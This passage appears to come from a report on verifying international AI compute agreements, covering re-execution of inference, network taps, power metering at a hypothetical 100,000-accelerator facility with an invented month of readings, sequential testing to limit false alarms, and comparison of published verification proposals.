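Cankaya argues that exact re-execution is possible if the operator avoids calculations whose order depends on chance and records the accelerator type, the model's parameters, the software versions, how the work was divided and how many requests ran together. Of these, only the number of requests run together changes constantly during inference. A prototype program that imitates an accelerator's order of operations has reproduced results for a language model with 4 billion parameters, but Cankaya has not optimized it for speed.

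Network packets can also vary even when the answer is identical. The operator could store the traffic exactly as the tap captured it, or use software that always divides an answer into packets the same way.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it, might eventually replace the secure environment. One published system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 accelerators could check about 11,000 requests a day. But these proofs work with whole numbers, and reproducing an accelerator's exact rounding within them remains unsolved.

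A successful re-execution also does not show how much computing the site did in total. It confirms the declared work, and the A100 analysis showed that this confirmation can narrow the bound from an energy reading.

### Fast links and copper cables

Taps on the outside fiber are cheap. Cankaya estimates that the hardware would cost $885,000 for a site with 200,000 accelerators, even if traffic were 100 times the expected customer traffic. This is about 0.01 percent of the site's $9.3 billion cost. The estimate excludes guards, inspections and the secure environment.

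| Location | Estimated cost as a share of the data center | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Outside fiber | About 0.01% | All traffic |
| Links to storage | 0.3–0.5% | Probably all traffic, as hashes |
| Optical links among servers or units | 0.2–1.5% | Random samples |

The links that connect a unit of 256 accelerators to other units could carry about 200 terabits per second in total. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on each link and using an optical switch to randomly select one at a time. Recording 0.01 percent of the traffic would still produce about 20 gigabits per second. A single gradient contains so many numbers that even a short sample could identify the training step it came from, as long as the operator labels it.

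Each splitter weakens the original signal. Measurements from Meta's data centers show that some links already receive little light, so splitters would probably cause more links to fail. Optical switches are also scarce. At one switch per 256 accelerators, 100 million accelerators would need about 390,000 switches. Manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023 and, according to one forecast, will make more than 50,000 in 2029.

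Copper cables inside racks are a more serious gap because electrical signals are harder to split than light. A tap would have to read and retransmit the signal, which adds delay, or the manufacturer would have to build a monitoring output into the rack's switches. Cankaya expects either solution to take at least a year to reach production.

For now, a single rack is too small for the largest training runs. A rack with 72 of the reference facility's accelerators would need about 110 years to execute 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 40 percent utilization. But inference and smaller training jobs could easily fit in one rack. Cankaya expects a planned Nvidia rack with 576 accelerators to be able to train a model comparable to the leading ones of early 2026. Its chips would have to be much faster than the reference accelerators, because 576 of those would need about 14 years for 10<sup>26</sup>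 operations.

### Keeping the records confidential

A verifier can learn something about the traffic from the hashes alone. If it guesses that a message contains a particular text, it can hash that text and look for a match. Cankaya suggests dividing the traffic at points that make such guessing impractical. The number of hashes may also indicate how busy the site is, as an energy total does.

The operator's plaintext archive is a greater risk, because it contains customers' conversations and the company's own work. It would also be large, since the reference facility would send out about 3.2 petabytes a day at full load. If software can recreate the packaging around each token exactly, the operator would need to store only about 52 terabytes of text a day, plus the prompts.

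Laws on data retention may limit how long an operator can keep such records, and therefore how far back the verifier can check.

### What has been built

Much of the equipment already exists. The German stock exchange uses 60 specialized network devices to copy and time-stamp trading traffic, and governments use secure network cards for classified data. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that operators could already build data centers with strictly separated sections and one-way data links using proven technology. The report aims to protect models from theft, but Cankaya's design needs similar barriers.

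Two organizations, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototype taps for AI verification, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. Amodo has also tested limits on the data rate of individual server trays. Cankaya's complete system, from the tap to re-execution by three independent computers, is still a design, and Cankaya says it needs engineering tests and attempts to defeat it. Inference would be the easiest workload to try first, because a closed unit can be small and its outside traffic is modest.

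## Combining the readings into an account of a declared facility

A verifier with power meters, network taps and telemetry at the same site can check the records against one another. Doing so month after month requires a plan that links each measurement to something the operator has declared.

### A metering plan for the reference facility

Suppose the reference facility has two halls, A and B, each with 50,000 accelerators and about 50 backup supply outputs. For each month, the operator declares the chip inventory, each hall's operating schedule, the total work, the kind of work, and the traffic on the network links that leave each hall.

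| What the verifier measures | How often | Declaration it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at the feed, generators and batteries | Continuously, as hourly totals | Operating schedule |
| Electricity used by cooling equipment | Continuously, as hourly totals | Operating schedule |
| Power at the 100 backup supply outputs | Continuously, several readings a second | Operating schedule and kind of work in each hall |
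| Bytes and hashes on all links that leave a hall | Continuously | Network links and kind of work |
| Power inputs of 200 servers | Random sample, changed from time to time | Accuracy of the telemetry |
| Serial numbers of 300 accelerators | Random sample each month, after a full count at the start | Chip inventory |
| Recorded requests and training steps, for re-execution | Random sample | Total work and kind of work |

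The meters and taps at the boundaries have to run continuously because an operator could otherwise use the unmeasured hours for secret work. Sampling is enough where there are many similar items and the operator can't predict which ones the verifier will choose. As with current probes, if 1,000 accelerators don't match the register, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

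Sampling also keeps the number of inspectors manageable. Harack and colleagues consider frequent full inspections infeasible because millions of AI chips are already in use. They propose that inspectors check all the hardware once, recheck parts of it after maintenance or when the verifier demands it, and make random visits. Cameras and monitored doors would cover the time between inspections.

The plan leaves out current probes because the reference accelerators have no supply cable of their own.

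### One month's declaration and readings

The figures below are invented and cover a 30-day month. The power figures for each hall include its share of cooling and losses.

| Item | Declared | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 | All 300 sampled serial numbers match the register |
| Hall A | Training at 70 MW for 25 days, then off, with 1 MW for other equipment | As declared |
| Hall B | Inference at an average of 50 MW | 50 MW for 12 days, then 55 MW |
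| Total energy | 78,120 MWh | 80,280 MWh |
| Total work | 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | No direct reading; all re-executed samples match |
| Kind of work in hall B | Inference only | Training rhythm at 12 outputs on ten nights |
| Traffic between halls | 4 TB from A to B | 108 TB from A to B, 104 TB from B to A |

The declared work is 4.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> training operations at 40 percent utilization and 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> inference operations at 15 percent. Three readings differ from the declaration: the total energy, the rhythm in hall B and the traffic between the halls.

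### Energy above the declared level

The site used 2,160 MWh (2.8 percent) more electricity than declared. The feed meter's error of 0.2 percent is much too small to explain the difference, but tests by Newkirk and colleagues showed that an honest operator's forecast could easily be off by 2.8 percent. The verifier therefore looks at where the extra electricity went.

Hourly totals show that the load rose by 5 MW on day 13 and stayed there. The backup supply outputs in hall B account for 3.6 MW of the increase, the cooling equipment for 1.2 MW, and conversion losses for 0.2 MW.

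The most likely explanation for the 3.6 MW is that customers sent more requests. In that case, the accelerators' telemetry should show the same increase, and traffic on the outside fiber should have grown by a similar proportion, about 8 percent. If both increases appear, the verifier re-executes some additional requests from those 18 days to confirm that the extra work was inference. If the telemetry shows no increase, inspectors search hall B for equipment missing from the register.

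The increase in cooling is harder to explain, because removing another 3.6 MW of heat at this site should take only about 0.2 MW of electricity. The other 1.0 MW could be due to hot weather or a faulty chiller, but it could also be powering about 790 undeclared accelerators and their servers wired to a cooling circuit. If the excess stays at 1.0 MW through cool nights, inspectors should trace the circuit.

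### A training rhythm in a hall declared for inference

On ten nights, the detectors at 12 of hall B's backup supply outputs recorded a training rhythm for nine hours a night. These outputs supply about 12,000 accelerators. If all of them were training at 40 percent utilization, they executed about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations over the ten nights, or one sixtieth of a 10<sup>26</sup> run. That amount would matter little under a limit on very large training runs, but it would violate a rule against any training in hall B.

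The operator might have used the quiet hours to test models on large sets of questions, a batch job that can produce such a rhythm. According to Kimpson and colleagues, a group of servers that only process prompts can produce a rhythm like this too. The cause might also be fine-tuning that the agreement permits but the operator forgot to declare.

The verifier first checks whether power rose and fell at the same moments at all 12 outputs, which would suggest a single large job. The operator then identifies the job, and the verifier re-executes randomly chosen parts of the work recorded on those nights. The operator could also run the job again while inspectors read the code, much as Scher and Thiergart propose for recording reference signatures. If the same power pattern appears, the operator's explanation is plausible. But a match would not prove that the same job ran on the earlier nights,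 so the verifier still needs to re-execute parts of the recorded work.

Once the verifier has confirmed the explanation, the job can go on the site's list of known periodic loads. Kimpson and colleagues warn that an operator who knows the list could shift the rhythm of a secret training run to a listed frequency. Each entry should therefore apply only to a particular job, at declared times and on declared servers.

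### Unexpected traffic between the halls

The operator declared that hall A would send hall B two finished models of 2 TB each. Over three days, the taps also recorded 52 bursts of 2 TB in each direction, about 83 minutes apart. The verifier would expect this pattern if both halls held copies of a trillion-parameter model, trained them in steps of 10 seconds and synchronized them every 500 steps.

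Storage systems that back up each other's files could also produce regular traffic, though it would be a coincidence if the two halls always had the same amount to send. Reinforcement learning is a less likely explanation because most of its traffic would go in one direction.

If the halls were training together and paused to exchange results, their power should have dipped at each burst, whereas a backup would barely affect the accelerators. The detectors also picked up no rhythm in hall B on those three days. Steady power during the bursts and the lack of a rhythm would both count against training, but an operator could have disguised the rhythm and spread out the exchanges. The verifier therefore asks to run a random sample of the recorded traffic through the secure environment, where software checks whether it consists of stored files or changes to a model's parameters.

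### False alarms from many meters

Suppose a site's meters and taps produce 1,000 independent tests a day, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. The expected number of false alarms is 1,000 × 0.001, or one a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is:

1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63 percent

To reduce this chance to 5 percent, the verifier would have to lower each test's false-alarm rate to about 0.005 percent, which would make the tests miss more violations.

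If the training detector examined every five-minute period at all 100 of the reference facility's backup supply outputs, it would run 28,800 tests a day, and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce 288 false alarms daily. One test per output per day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, would produce about three false alarms a month.

Real tests are not fully independent, because hot weather affects all the chillers at once and one batch job can affect many outputs. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but they cluster, with many quiet days and an occasional day with dozens.

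The verifier can also wait until several meters agree. If each of hall B's 50 outputs has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent a day, at least one will cause a false alarm about every 20 days. Two will cause one on the same day less than once every two years if the errors are independent. But this rule doesn't prevent a false alarm from a harmless batch job that produces the same rhythm at 12 outputs.

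### Sequential testing

A verifier who checks the evidence every five minutes and stops as soon as it looks bad will eventually accuse an honest operator. Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of observation, however often the verifier looks.

Kimpson and colleagues use such a test to combine their detector's results. They compare the score of each five-minute window with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run:

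p = (1 + number of comparison scores at least as high) / 5,001

A small p means that the score would be unusual for a site without such a run. The test turns p into a multiplier, e, and multiplies together the values from all windows so far:

e = 1 / (2√p)

| p | e |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 35 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

The test raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. If every window has a p of 0.01, and so an e of 5, this takes five windows, or 25 minutes, because 5<sup>5</sup> is 3,125. On a site without a large training run, e averages no more than 1. If the windows are also independent, the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, by Ville's inequality.

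With a limit of 20 instead of 1,000, two such windows would be enough, so the alarm would come after 10 minutes, but the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 5 percent. The waiting time grows with the logarithm of the limit, so cutting the risk of a false accusation by a factor of 50 only slightly more than doubles the wait. Since a large training run lasts for weeks, a verifier has time to use the higher limit.

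In the simulations, an operator tried to hide training by varying the amount of work in each step. When the variation also tripled the average step, the test caught 68 percent of runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. When the average stayed the same, the test caught 44 percent within an hour and 75 percent within six hours. In 25 of these 200 runs, the evidence did not grow on average, so the test would not catch them however long the verifier watched.

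A test that has run for a long time also reacts slowly. On a site without a large training run, the product typically shrinks by about 18 percent per window and falls to around 10<sup>−24</sup> after a day. If training then begins and every window has a p of 0.01, the alarm takes 39 windows (more than three hours) instead of five. The verifier can limit the delay by starting a new test each day, but each new test adds up to a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm.

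The guarantee also fails if the same harmless job runs every night, because the windows are then not independent. Calibrating on the site's own readings, which is already necessary for the detector's threshold, would also help with this problem.

### From an alarm to an accusation

Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could respond in stages to ambiguous findings. The verifier would first ask for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in arms control, and then investigate the suspicious hall or organization more closely. If doubts remained, the tests could release more information, or more people could examine the operator's declarations. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation.

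The IAEA sometimes responds to ambiguous findings by having a plant's whole inventory remeasured, which is slow and expensive. The equivalent at the reference facility would be to count all 100,000 accelerators.

Later stages are more burdensome, so they should require stronger evidence. With the sequential test, the verifier might ask a question when the product reaches 20, send inspectors at 1,000 and demand a pause only after re-execution has failed. An early question does little harm if the alarm is false, so the verifier can react quickly without making an accusation.

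### Which rules metering can support

The rules an agreement might contain differ in how much a verifier must know beyond the meter readings. The table ranks four of them, starting with the one metering supports best.

| Rule | Main readings | What else the verifier must establish |
|---|---|---|
| A hall is switched off | Power close to zero | All power sources have meters |
| A site stays below a power ceiling | Total power | All power sources have meters |
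| A hall does no training | Fast power readings and network traffic | How permitted work, training and disguised training differ |
| Total operations stay below a limit | Energy, chip-hours and re-executed samples | Energy per operation or utilization, and the amount of declared work |

Verifying a shutdown or a power ceiling requires the fewest assumptions because the verifier doesn't have to work out what the accelerators were doing. A power ceiling limits the quantity the meter measures, and a chip without power can't compute.

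Hall A drew 1 MW during the five days it was off, for network equipment, pumps and lighting. If all of this electricity had secretly gone to accelerators using 0.51 pJ per operation, the energy measured for additional 8-bit operations in the A100 tests, they could have executed 8.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than 1 percent of a 10<sup>26</sup> run. The verifier can therefore rule out a run of that size by a wide margin, even if newer chips need somewhat less energy.

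Scher and Thiergart think verifying a shutdown is highly feasible within a year. They suggest checking the site's power draw and on-site generation, and possibly using thermal imaging. Their main concern is that a complete shutdown would also interrupt important non-AI computing, so they advise against running it in the same data center as AI.

Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares ways to enforce AI agreements and gives shutdown an important role. Where other checks leave doubt, the operator would switch off the hardware and the verifier would continuously confirm that it stayed off. As a last resort, the whole facility would shut down.

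A power ceiling is almost as easy to verify. At a ceiling of 70 MW for the reference facility, the feed meter and its transformers would have a combined error of about 0.25 MW, as much power as 180 accelerators use. But a ceiling limits computation only indirectly. If the operator replaced the accelerators with chips that did twice as many operations per joule, 70 MW would support twice as much computing. The agreement would have to lower the ceiling as chips improved or also limit the number and type of chips.

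Rules against training are harder to enforce because verifying them depends on recognizing patterns that an operator can change. In 2025, Harack and colleagues wrote that even detailed power data from inside a data center could not reliably identify the workload. Tests on single accelerators have since done considerably better, but detection at the feed has worked only in simulations. Scher and Thiergart suspect that an operator could make training resemble inference by slowing it about 20 percent. They prefer limits on network capacity, which work regardless of the power trace.

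The last step is to count total operations. Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggested in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that a site's energy use could be converted into a reasonable estimate of its operations, but cautioned that this might reveal only large violations. The later A100 measurements showed how imprecise such an estimate can be.

Scher and Thiergart instead ask whether the unexplained chip-hours are enough for a violation. The reference facility has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If re-execution and other checks account for 95 percent of them, 3.6 million remain, enough for 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations at 40 percent utilization. That is far too few for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but twelve such months would provide more than half the operations needed.

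An agreement could also limit how many chips each country owns. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier would then have to check only that there were no large undeclared clusters, not what the chips were doing.

### Where published proposals place metering

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, including the four by Baker et al., Harack et al., Scher and Thiergart et al., and Wasil et al. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras, but only four include devices outside the chips, such as power sensors and network taps, to verify what known chips are doing. Five would monitor electricity use to find hidden sites.

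| Proposal | Power measurement | Network measurement | Inspectors, cameras and personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | One of six main methods, combined with re-execution | Another of the six | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence are main methods; inspections and cameras are supplements |
| Scher and Thiergart | Confirms shutdown; recognizes declared work after inspectors have seen the code | Limits on traffic between groups of chips | Inspections and cameras can begin early; interviews and whistleblowers help with many rules |
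| Harack and colleagues | Additional check on other evidence | Records traffic at the edge of the site and of groups of chips | Inspectors check hardware and investigate |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Part of continuous monitoring | Part of continuous monitoring | Inspectors and cameras work alongside the meters |

The largest disagreement is over inspections and cameras. Baker and colleagues treat them as supplements because an operator could get around them or because they cover too little on their own. Their sixth main method uses security features built into the chips. They expect each of the six, once fully developed, to be able to verify compliance without the others. For now, they consider whistleblower programs and interviews the most readily available, because these need little new technology and hundreds of people work on a leading AI model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4,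 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. This advantage could shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

Scher and Thiergart give physical access a larger role. Inspectors who can read the code don't need a sensor to determine whether a program is training a model, but few governments would want to grant that access.

Harack and colleagues value power readings mainly as a separate source of evidence. An operator who falsified the network records would also have to produce matching power, heat and sound readings, and each additional type of sensor would make the deception harder. They expect whole-site readings to give very little information about the computations inside.

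### Mixed hardware

All these proposals are harder to apply at sites that also do other kinds of computing. Ordinary servers add to the power reading, and accelerators can run weather simulations and other scientific programs. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to ordinary processors where possible. Otherwise, the verifier would need another way to check it, such as examining the code. Baker and colleagues would also ask whether the declaration makes sense, since an AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion on weather simulations would deserve a closer look.

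Older accelerators may lack the security features that some checks require. Koopmanschap and Barten expect external measurements to help with these chips, but say it is an open question whether such methods can cover every case. Their analysis excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors.

### Undeclared sites

Meters at a declared site can't reveal a secret data center elsewhere, even if the declared site's accounts balance. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing declared sites with information about a country's power grid. But a 10 MW data center, which could run roughly 10,000 accelerators like the H100, can look much like a factory or a cryptocurrency mine to a utility. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 such mines in the United States. Wasil and colleagues add that an operator could hide a data center's electricity use by building the data center inside a power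 plant.

Satellite images work better for large sites. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, software found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The reference facility, at 140 MW, would be easy to find. If its operator divided the accelerators among 100 buildings, each building would draw only 1.4 MW and could have the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel.

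Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onward instead of relying on a search for secret buildings. Tracking works best for new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, of the about 20 million AI chips produced so far, on the order of a million have no known owner, enough to fill ten sites the size of the reference facility.
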